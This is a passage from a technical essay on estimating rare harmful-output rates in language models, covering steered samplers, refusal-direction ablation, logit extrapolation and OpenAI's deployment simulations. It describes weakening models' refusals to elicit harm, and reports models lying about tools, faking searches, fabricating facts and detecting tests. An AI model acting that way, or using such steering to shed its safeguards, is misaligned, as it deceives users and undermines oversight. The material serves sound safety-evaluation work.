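Here r is the share of the sampler's outputs that are harmful, and χ² measures how much the sampler's mix of failures differs from the target's. The next table applies the formula to outputs C and D. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the total.

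| Sampler | Harmful share r | C and D among its failures | Scarcity of failures | Uneven weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 90% and 10% | 99 | 100 | 199 |
| Target itself | 1.5% | 60% and 40% | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Unsafe model, broad | 50% | 90% and 10% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unsafe model, narrow | 50% | 99.9% and 0.1% | 1 | 319 | 320 |
| Ideal | 100% | 60% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

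The broad unsafe model needs about a twentieth as many samples as running the target. The narrow unsafe model hardly ever writes D, so it needs nearly five times as many samples as running the target, even though half of its outputs are harmful.

An old, well-behaved model is nearly the opposite of the ideal sampler. Its safety training has made r small, and a new kind of failure is by definition one that the old model almost never writes.

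### Steering a model towards failure

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* credits Wu and Hilton with formalising the estimation of low probabilities in language models. In 2024 they asked how often a random prompt makes a particular token the model's most likely next token. Their samplers favour prompts that raise that token's score, and the importance weights correct for this choice of prompts. The model's response to each prompt is deterministic.

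In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and reweight the answers. They sample from a version of the target model with a weakened tendency to refuse. To find a "refusal direction", they average the model's internal activations over 128 harmful prompts and over 128 harmless ones, then take the difference. While the model generates an answer, they subtract an adjustable part of its activations along that direction. This requires access to the model's weights but no training.

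A steered model can drift far from the target, so Angell and colleagues make two adjustments. The first is mixing, in which the sampler draws each token from a blend of the steered model and the target that gives the target a share α. The blend's probability for a token is at least α times the target's, so each token multiplies the weight by at most 1/α. This guarantees overlap, but the bound multiplies across tokens and is still enormous for a whole response.

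The second adjustment, switching, has the unsafe model write only the first few tokens and the target model write the rest. After the switch, the two probabilities are equal and cancel, so the weight is a product of only a few ratios. If the switch comes after ten tokens and α is 0.5, no weight can exceed 1,024. Switching works well for refusals, because whether a model refuses often depends on its first few words. It helps less with failures that develop late in a response.

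Mixing whole responses would give a tighter bound on the importance weights than mixing tokens. If the target model generates the entire response with probability α and the unsafe model generates it otherwise, the weight relative to this mixture is at most 1/α, regardless of the response's length. However, a fraction α of the samples then comes from the target model and rarely contains a failure.

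Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by first generating answers with random settings. They then pick the setting that gives the harmful answers the highest average log probability, after weighting those answers to match the target. They do this on 10% of the queries and use one setting for all of them.

### What the comparison with direct sampling covers

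The main test used five safety-trained models and 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training). A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. For each query, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 reweighted samples with one from 10,000 direct samples, and the two generally agreed. They report that, across their experiments, reweighting matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and estimated rates of around 1 in 10,000 with only 500 samples.

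The direct samples also show how much a single answer can miss.

| Model | Harmful when asked once | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 | No harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of queries | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 82.1% |

The comparison excludes every query in the last column, because a direct estimate of zero can't be compared on a logarithmic scale. For the two safest models, this removes most of the queries, including those with the rarest failures. For the rare cases that remain, the direct estimates are biased upwards. A query with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 samples, and if it does, the direct estimate is at least ten times too high.

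Even when the true rate is near 1 in 10,000, the direct estimate is a weak standard because its confidence interval is wide. In 10,000 samples, one failure gives an exact 95% interval of about 2.5 to 560 per million, and ten failures give about 480 to 1,840 per million. The test is therefore informative about rates of 1 in 1,000 or more but is of little use for rates of 1 in 100,000.

Angell and colleagues also raised all estimates below 1 in a million to 1 in a million. If the direct estimate is 1 in 10,000 and the reweighted one is practically zero, the recorded error is only a factor of 100. This floor makes severe underestimates, the most dangerous error in a safety test, look smaller than they are.

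Some individual estimates are far too low for the direct samples to check. For Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a query about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, one such failure would occur about every 200 billion runs on average. The estimate also implies that none of the harmful answers in the sample had a weight above 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the sampler found only failures that Phi-4 would practically never write. A reworded version of the query had an estimated rate of 1.5 in 1,000, some 300 million times higher. The rewording might explain the gap, or the sampler might have missed the original query's more likely failures.

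There is better evidence that the estimates rank prompts correctly. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each query and picked the one with the highest estimated rate. They then sampled 100 direct answers to each of 100 queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the queries in their original wording and 61% in the selected rewording. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

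They did not test how often confidence intervals around the reweighted estimates contain the true rate. The only interval they discuss is an exact one for the direct estimate. Their results support using reweighting to find prompts with relatively high risk, but don't establish an honest upper bound on any prompt's risk.

Judge errors also matter more after reweighting. Suppose the target refuses a query 99% of the time and the sampler refuses it 1% of the time. Each refusal in the sample then has an average weight of 99. If the judge mistakes one of them for a harmful answer in a sample of 1,000, the estimated failure rate rises by about 10 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for the same mistake in direct sampling.

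### Rarer events and a rerun

Liu, Didier and colleagues reran this method as a baseline for their own in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. On harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, with five runs of 1,024 samples each, its average estimate was 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods. Five runs of direct sampling at the same size would together have had standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. However, the rerun is a poor test of sampling harmful outputs on purpose, because the sampler produced them less often than the target model in two of the three categories.

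In another of their tests, the sampler did fail often. A small story-writing model produced toxic text about 1.2 times in 100,000, and the baseline sampler steered it to do so 45% of the time. With 14,336 samples per run, the standard deviation of the sampler's estimates was still three times the true rate, which is worse than the figure of about 2.4 times for direct sampling. But the sampler gave an estimate of zero in only 11% of runs, while direct sampling would do so in 84%. A few very large overestimates can dominate a standard deviation even when most estimates are useful.

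For this reason, Yang and colleagues measure the logarithmic error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within. They retrain a copy of the target to produce the event more often, penalizing it for departing from the target's token probabilities. Most of their events are the appearance of a particular token, so they can calculate reference rates as low as one in a billion. At each position in an ordinary run, they add the probability that the model would write the token there for the first time. Every run then helps to estimate the rate, even if the token never appears.

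In 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate, for events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the method used roughly 950 times less computation. When an event required three words in any order, the sampler had to cover every order, which reduced the advantage to at most 11 times, and most real harms have many more forms than this.

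This measure is closer to a coverage test than anything in the StrongREJECT comparison. With 128 samples, the 95% error for events rarer than 1 in 10 million averaged about 1.2 powers of ten, or a factor of 15. Yang and colleagues could measure this error only because they knew the true rates. A developer facing an unfamiliar kind of harm wouldn't know them, and couldn't tell from the observed weights whether the sampler had missed a group of failures.

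Liu and colleagues generate every token with the target model, so they don't need to build an unsafe one. Their method starts many responses, pauses at intervals, and sorts the unfinished texts into groups by how likely they seem to end in harm. It copies texts in the groups that seem more likely to end in harm and drops some from the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is unbiased even if the sorting is poor. In the story-writing test, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, a modest gain compared with what Yang and colleagues achieved on much rarer events.

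### From single prompts to many

A developer cannot predict what will happen across a million different prompts from the rate for one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from the worst prompts by extrapolation. For each test prompt, they compute the probability q that it elicits the behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log q). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each score. They extend this line to estimate the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

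When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the worst prompt among 90,000, its forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse tests. It underestimated that risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a lognormal curve to all the prompts.

Most of these tests replaced q with something easier to compute, such as the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling enough answers to measure q directly took too much computation. The estimates of Angell and colleagues can replace that direct measurement. They used these estimates to predict the worst-case risk among 7,725 reworded queries from 30% of the queries.

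Extrapolating from the worst observed prompts fails if a different kind of prompt causes the damage. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) identifies the dangerous case as a small group of high-failure tasks that the test set usually misses but deployment includes. If deployment contains three such tasks on average and the test set is a hundredth the size of deployment, the test set has about a 3% chance of containing one. This is the same as the problem of new failures, except that the sample misses prompts rather than answers.

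### Extrapolating between two models

In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri introduced logit-path extrapolation, which also uses an unsafe model but doesn't compute any weights. It blends the target model's logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities, with those of a less safe version of the same model. It then measures the failure rate at blends where failures are common and extends the trend to the target. The AI company Goodfire had earlier made rare behaviour appear more often by exaggerating the difference between two models' logits instead of interpolating between them.

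Let α be 1 for the target and 0 for the less safe model. At each step the blend gives a token a probability proportional to

(target's probability)^α × (less safe model's probability)^(1−α).

The logarithm of this product is linear in α. If a single token decides whether an output is harmful, the log failure rate is therefore also nearly linear in α, apart from the effect of rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1.

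Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B and a modified model with the refusal direction removed, using 200 harmful prompts. They took the prompts that had produced no harmful answer in 100 direct runs and tried to identify which would produce at least one in 100,000 runs. The method separated the prompts that would from those that would not as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. It also did better than importance sampling, but the importance sampler was just the modified model, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use. The result therefore does not show that extrapolation does better than a well-chosen sampler.

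The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the failing group receives a higher estimate than one from the other group. Dividing every estimate by 1,000 would not change this measure, so the result shows that the method sorts prompts well, but not that the estimated rates are accurate. The test did not examine confidence intervals.

Extending the line magnifies small errors. Suppose the failure rate is 50% at α = 0.3 and 1% at α = 0.6. The line through these points predicts about 54 failures per million at α = 1. If one more failure in 100 runs raises the second rate to 2%, the prediction rises to about 270 per million. Fitting the line to more points reduces this sensitivity.

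Pernice and Aranguri describe the straight trend as an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere, and if it doesn't hold, more runs cannot correct the resulting error. A commenter on their work gave an example in which it fails. The target model calls the user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million. The less safe model often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". As the blend moves towards the less safe model, "numbskull" becomes more frequent and soon accounts for nearly all the insults. The fitted line then predicts one insult in a million answers at the target, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

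In general, adding up several kinds of failure bends the log rate so that the fitted line ends too low. Rescaling the probabilities bends it the other way, but the two effects need not cancel. Importance sampling also does badly in this example, since "buffoon" would hardly ever appear in the sample. But its estimate approaches the true rate as the number of samples grows, while the extrapolated estimate may not.

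The commenter suggested capping how much more likely the less safe model can make any token, and spreading the excess probability over the other tokens. Pernice and Aranguri liked the idea but said it was closer to a way of choosing a sampler for importance sampling than to path extrapolation. They describe the cap fairly, but their reply doesn't answer the objection to the straight line.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reduces the labelling that extrapolation requires. It labels a single batch at one level of amplification and calculates the slope of the log failure rate from the token probabilities recorded during generation. This works because the slope equals the average, over the harmful outputs, of the rate at which each output's log probability changes with amplification. The method still assumes that the slope stays about the same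 all the way to the target. If the slope instead changes at a constant rate, the error in the log failure rate grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance turns an error of a factor of 7 into one of about 2,400 (7⁴).

### Logs designed for later reweighting

Although last year's logs are fixed, a developer can decide what to record now. The experiments suggest sending a small share of prompts to a sampler that deliberately produces a wider range of outputs, as well as to the deployed model. The sampler would run offline, so users would never see its answers, and agents would act only in a simulated environment.

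A calculation with the earlier example of a new failure shows the possible gain. The old model writes this failure 0.0006 times per million and the new model 6 times per million. Suppose that 10,000 of a million logged answers come from a broad sampler that writes it once in 1,000 answers. The logs then contain ten examples on average instead of 0.0006. Against the mixture of the two samplers, each example has a weight of

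0.000006 / (0.99 × 0.0000000006 + 0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.6,

instead of 10,000. The estimated rate of the new failure is 6 per million with a standard error of 1.9, about as precise as 1.7 million fresh runs would give.

This is a best case because it assumes that the sampler produces each form of the failure in the same proportion as the future model. If the failure has two equally common forms and the sampler produces only one, the estimate will usually be half the true rate, and nothing in the logs will show the error. The weights also cover whole responses, so they include all the variation that earlier measurements found between ordinary models.

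Switching cannot shorten these weights as it did for Angell and colleagues. In their experiment, the target model finished each response, so the later tokens cancelled. Here the target does not exist yet, and if the old model finishes a response, every remaining token still contributes a ratio between the new model and the old one. Blending in the old model has the same limitation, because it bounds the weights for the old model's outputs but not for the new model's.

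The developer could instead save the sampler's first few tokens and have the new model finish the responses when it is ready. The weights would then be computed only over the saved tokens. The new endings would need new labels, so this loses the main advantage of old logs, which is reusing existing labels. But it still concentrates the labeling on responses that are more likely to be harmful.

The sampler should not be tuned too closely to the current definition of harm. Liu and colleagues widened the definition after sampling by lowering the toxicity score at which a story counts as harmful. Estimates that reused the steered sampler's outputs were 20%, 36% and 58% too low as the threshold dropped. Estimates from their own method, in which the target model generates every token, stayed within about 14%. A sampler built for the old definition is not steered toward outputs that only the new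 one counts as harmful. Several different samplers, such as a steered model, a less safety-trained version and the deployed model at a higher temperature, would cover more possibilities than one highly optimised sampler.

For each answer, the log should contain the exact tokens, their probabilities under the sampling rule, and the chance that the prompt went to that sampler. The developer should avoid rules that set some token probabilities to zero, and keep every sampler available for rescoring. If the log also stores the judge's graded score, the developer can change the threshold later without new labels. If the definition of harm changes in more than its threshold, a new judge will have to score the answers again.

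## Deployed systems: reusing logged prompts instead of logged answers

A developer can avoid weighting outputs by reusing only the prompts in old logs. For each logged conversation, the developer deletes the old model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and labels the replacement. These are fresh samples from the new model on realistic prompts, so failures appear at the new model's rate, even if the old model never produced them, and the two models' outputs need not overlap. However, every new reply needs a label, and by the rule of three, bounding the failure rate at 1 in 100,000 still takes 300,000 replies with no failures.

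Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it among the company's regular methods. Real prompts also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a detector built on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as a test. For conventional test suites, the figure was at least 98.9%.

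### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used GPT-5 Thinking to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

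The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows whether sampling noise alone could explain the gap between forecast and outcome.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Within sampling noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | yes |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | yes |
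| Confirmation hacking (needless questions) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | yes |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | no |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | no |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | no |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | no |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation forecast a rate far below the previous model's, but the actual rate more than tripled. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases.

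Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the existing test in 7. Three of the existing test's six misses were for extremism, where every model scored zero failures, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the existing test in 7. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than guessing. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the existing test in 9.

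A simpler method is to assume that each rate will stay the same. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but not on average (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but that comparison favors the simulation because the assumption of no change is wrong by at least that factor in all of them. A developer also doesn't know in advance which categories those will be. The simulation was more accurate than rates derived from the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

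### The missing forecast intervals

The study gives point forecasts with bars of one standard error for sampling noise, but no forecast intervals, so it reports no coverage. Rough 95% intervals can be calculated from the sample sizes, about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Allowing for sampling noise in both the forecast and the realised rate, these intervals would have contained the realised rate in only 11 of the 20 categories. In eight of the nine misses, the model misbehaved more often than forecast.

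These misses come from differences between simulation and deployment, which a standard error does not include. Heavy-tailed weights played no part, because every reply had a weight of 1. An interval reaching a factor of four in either direction would have contained 19 of the 20 rates, but that width was chosen after seeing the errors, so similar coverage is not guaranteed for the next release.

One part of the study resembles an honest bound. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate of 1 in 35,000 or more. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 turns would contain 20 examples on average, and the chance of it containing fewer than 10 is 0.5%. If there were as many as ten new kinds, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than 10 times is at most 5%. The audit found no new kinds. The bound assumes that the audit notices anything that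 occurs at least ten times. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of a retrospective finding that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. The bound also uses traffic from after GPT-5.4's release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds a noise band, but uses it to test the simulator on a model that is already deployed. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the resulting failure rates with those in actual use. The median error was a factor of 1.2. The band covers the errors that noise alone would produce 90% of the time, which is a factor of about 2.1 either way when each sample contains ten failures. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

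### Simulated tools

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any gap between that replay and real use must come from the simulated environment, since the prompts and the model are the same. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected.

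Tools are harder to correct. An agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, websites and databases. These resources have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model can't safely act on the live versions. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tested the method on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. When shown a real and a simulated continuation, a judge picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without the extra information.

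A result near 50% shows that typical simulations look real to this judge, which was built on the same model as the simulator. It provides little evidence about a rare tool response that provokes a rare failure. The more the new model's behaviour differs from the old model's, the less information the original conversation gives the simulator, so a milder form of the overlap problem remains.

Some companies accept a narrower test. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank invents responses for tools that change data instead of running them, which leaves side effects and backend behaviour untested. Its batches of 100 simulated conversations take under ten minutes and catch broken tool calls, but 100 runs without a failure only put an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks,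 in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with no flags, a sample of that size could not rule out a rate of 50 per million.

### When users change what they ask

Replayed prompts come from past traffic, and the new model's users may ask for different things. Weighting the prompts can correct for this. Each kind of prompt gets a weight v, its share of future traffic divided by its share of the logs. The new model generates the replies both in the replay and in future traffic, so the probability of the reply cancels and v is the entire weight, with no product over tokens.

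Suppose the logs are 80% ordinary chat and 20% coding, and the release will change the mix to 60% and 40%. The new model fails 5 times per million in chat and 30 times per million in coding. An unweighted replay gives 10 failures per million. The weights are 0.75 for chat and 2 for coding, and the weighted replay gives the correct 15. The average weight of a failure in the future traffic is 1.75, so a million replays are as precise as about 570,000 runs on that traffic.

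Weighting the logged prompts is enough if three conditions hold. The developer must know the future mix of prompt kinds, which usually requires a forecast or a limited release. Within each kind, old and future prompts must be equally likely to cause a failure. Every kind of future prompt must also appear in the logs. If 1% of future prompts are of a new kind, perhaps because the release adds a feature, an upper bound on the failure rate that assumes nothing about those prompts must add 10,000 failures per million prompts.

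The measured effect of changing prompts has been modest so far. The remaining factor of 2.5 for GPT-5.4 is the error from using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's own, though the two models were released only months apart. Williams and colleagues also found that rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between neighbouring models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of the variation within a deployment, but that variation is still a reason to use the most recent logs.

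WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, is a harder test, but outside auditors can use it without a company's private logs. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, included more models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents than for the others, probably because WildChat contains few conversations of that kind.

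### Earlier turns and missing conversations

Prompt weights alone are exact only for the first reply in a conversation, because later logged prompts include the old model's earlier replies. The new model would have written different replies, and users would have responded differently. To correct for this with weights, the developer would have to multiply v by π1/π0 for every earlier reply, which brings back the sequence-level weights that replay was meant to avoid.

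The bias can be large if a failure builds up over several turns. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only after it has accepted a user's false belief earlier in the conversation. If the old model accepts such beliefs in 1 in 1,000 conversations and the new one in 1 in 10, replaying only the last turn underestimates the new model's failure rate by a factor of 100.

Williams and colleagues replayed single replies because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. That may hold for ordinary chat but not for agents that work for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured these failures, and the company paused access to the model.

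Logs also leave out some conversations. The ChatGPT data exclude temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attachments, and users who do not let their data be used to improve models. If the excluded conversations are 10% of traffic and fail ten times as often as the rest, the overall failure rate is 1.9 times the rate in the logs.

Safety filters affect reweighting and replay differently. OpenAI blocks some unsafe outputs of GPT-5.6 while the model is writing them. If a filter removes 90% of harmful outputs before they reach the log, a reweighted estimate is one tenth of the true value, even with perfect weights. Replay does not need the blocked reply, because the new model writes its own. But replay is still biased if the filter deletes the whole conversation, or if users give up after a block and never send the later messages that would have caused a failure.

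### When most alarms are false

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and that the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies. A million replies then contain about 10 real failures and 100 false alarms, so about ten of every eleven flagged replies are harmless, and the raw estimate is about 11 times the true rate.

The standard correction comes from medical testing. Let q be the share of outputs the judge flags, s the share of real failures it catches and f the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags. Flags come from both groups, so q = sp + f(1 − p), which gives

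p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Subtracting f removes the false alarms on average, and dividing by s − f makes up for the misses. But the correction can't remove the random variation in the number of false alarms. With s = 1 and f known exactly, a million replies give an estimate of 10 per million with a standard error of 10.5, compared with 3.2 for perfect labels. The 95% interval runs from 0 to about 31. If the judge catches only half the failures, the standard error rises to about 20.

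In practice, f is also uncertain. If f is 1.2 in 10,000 but the developer assumes 1 in 10,000, the estimate is 30 per million instead of 10. Measuring f with a standard error of 3 per million would take about 11 million outputs already known to be harmless.

Having people check the 110 flagged outputs takes much less work. If their labels are correct, this removes the false alarms and restores most of the lost precision, but it does not find the failures that the judge missed. To show that the judge misses fewer than 10 per million, people would have to check 300,000 unflagged outputs and find no failures. An upper bound requires either that many careful labels or an assumption about the judge.

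Judge errors also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Williams and colleagues used the same judge before and after release, so a steady rate of false alarms adds the same amount to the forecast and the measured rate. If there are 100 false alarms per million and the true rate doubles from 10 to 20 per million, the flagged rate rises only from 110 to 120, and a forecast of no change appears to be off by 9%. The effect is strongest for the rarest categories, where OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise.

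The judge may also favour models related to it. Sheahan and Carroll raised this possibility about their own study, in which GPT-5.4 compared 15 models from four companies. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3, another OpenAI model, hardly changed the ranking, but two judges from one company could share that preference.

As with the steered samplers, false alarms cause more error when logs are reweighted. A single false alarm with a weight of 10,000 adds 1% to an estimate from a million old logs. The weights of harmless outputs did not matter with perfect labels, but with a false alarm rate of f they add about f · E0[w²]/n to the variance. With lognormal weights and f = 1 in 10,000, false alarms alone contribute a standard error of 74 per million at a KL of 2 and about 1,500 per million at a KL of 5, compared with 10 per million for replayed answers. Subtracting f from the estimate does not help much,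 because a typical sample lacks the largest weights, so its false alarms add less than f.

### Learned simulators for agents

A developer with logs from an agent can also train a model of the agent's surroundings. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* does this with a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise. The model learns from logged tasks to predict what the agent will observe after each action, such as the next web page. The new agent reads the prediction and chooses an action, then the model predicts the next observation, and this repeats until the task ends. A separate predictor supplies the rewards. This method doesn't multiply importance weights across steps, but an error in one prediction can still affect all later ones.

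The method also steers the simulated observations towards situations that suit the new agent's behaviour. According to the paper, steering at full strength reproduces the new agent's real trajectories exactly if the learned model is perfect. But the formula omits the old agent's probabilities, which are unknown, so the result is generally wrong, because a real website's response to an action does not depend on what the agent will do afterwards.

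Suppose a tool call fails half the time. After a success, both agents take the same next step. After a failure, the old agent tries again 90% of the time and looks for a way around the restriction 10% of the time, while the new agent tries again 10% of the time and looks for a way around it 90% of the time. The formula weights each response by how often the two agents would then choose the same action, which is 100% after a success and 18% after a failure. At full strength, the simulated tool fails only 15% of the time. If the new agent's harmful behaviour follows failed calls, the simulation underestimates how often it occurs.

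The steering strength is adjustable. The paper reports accurate rankings of agents by average reward, but the rankings do not show whether this bias is present.
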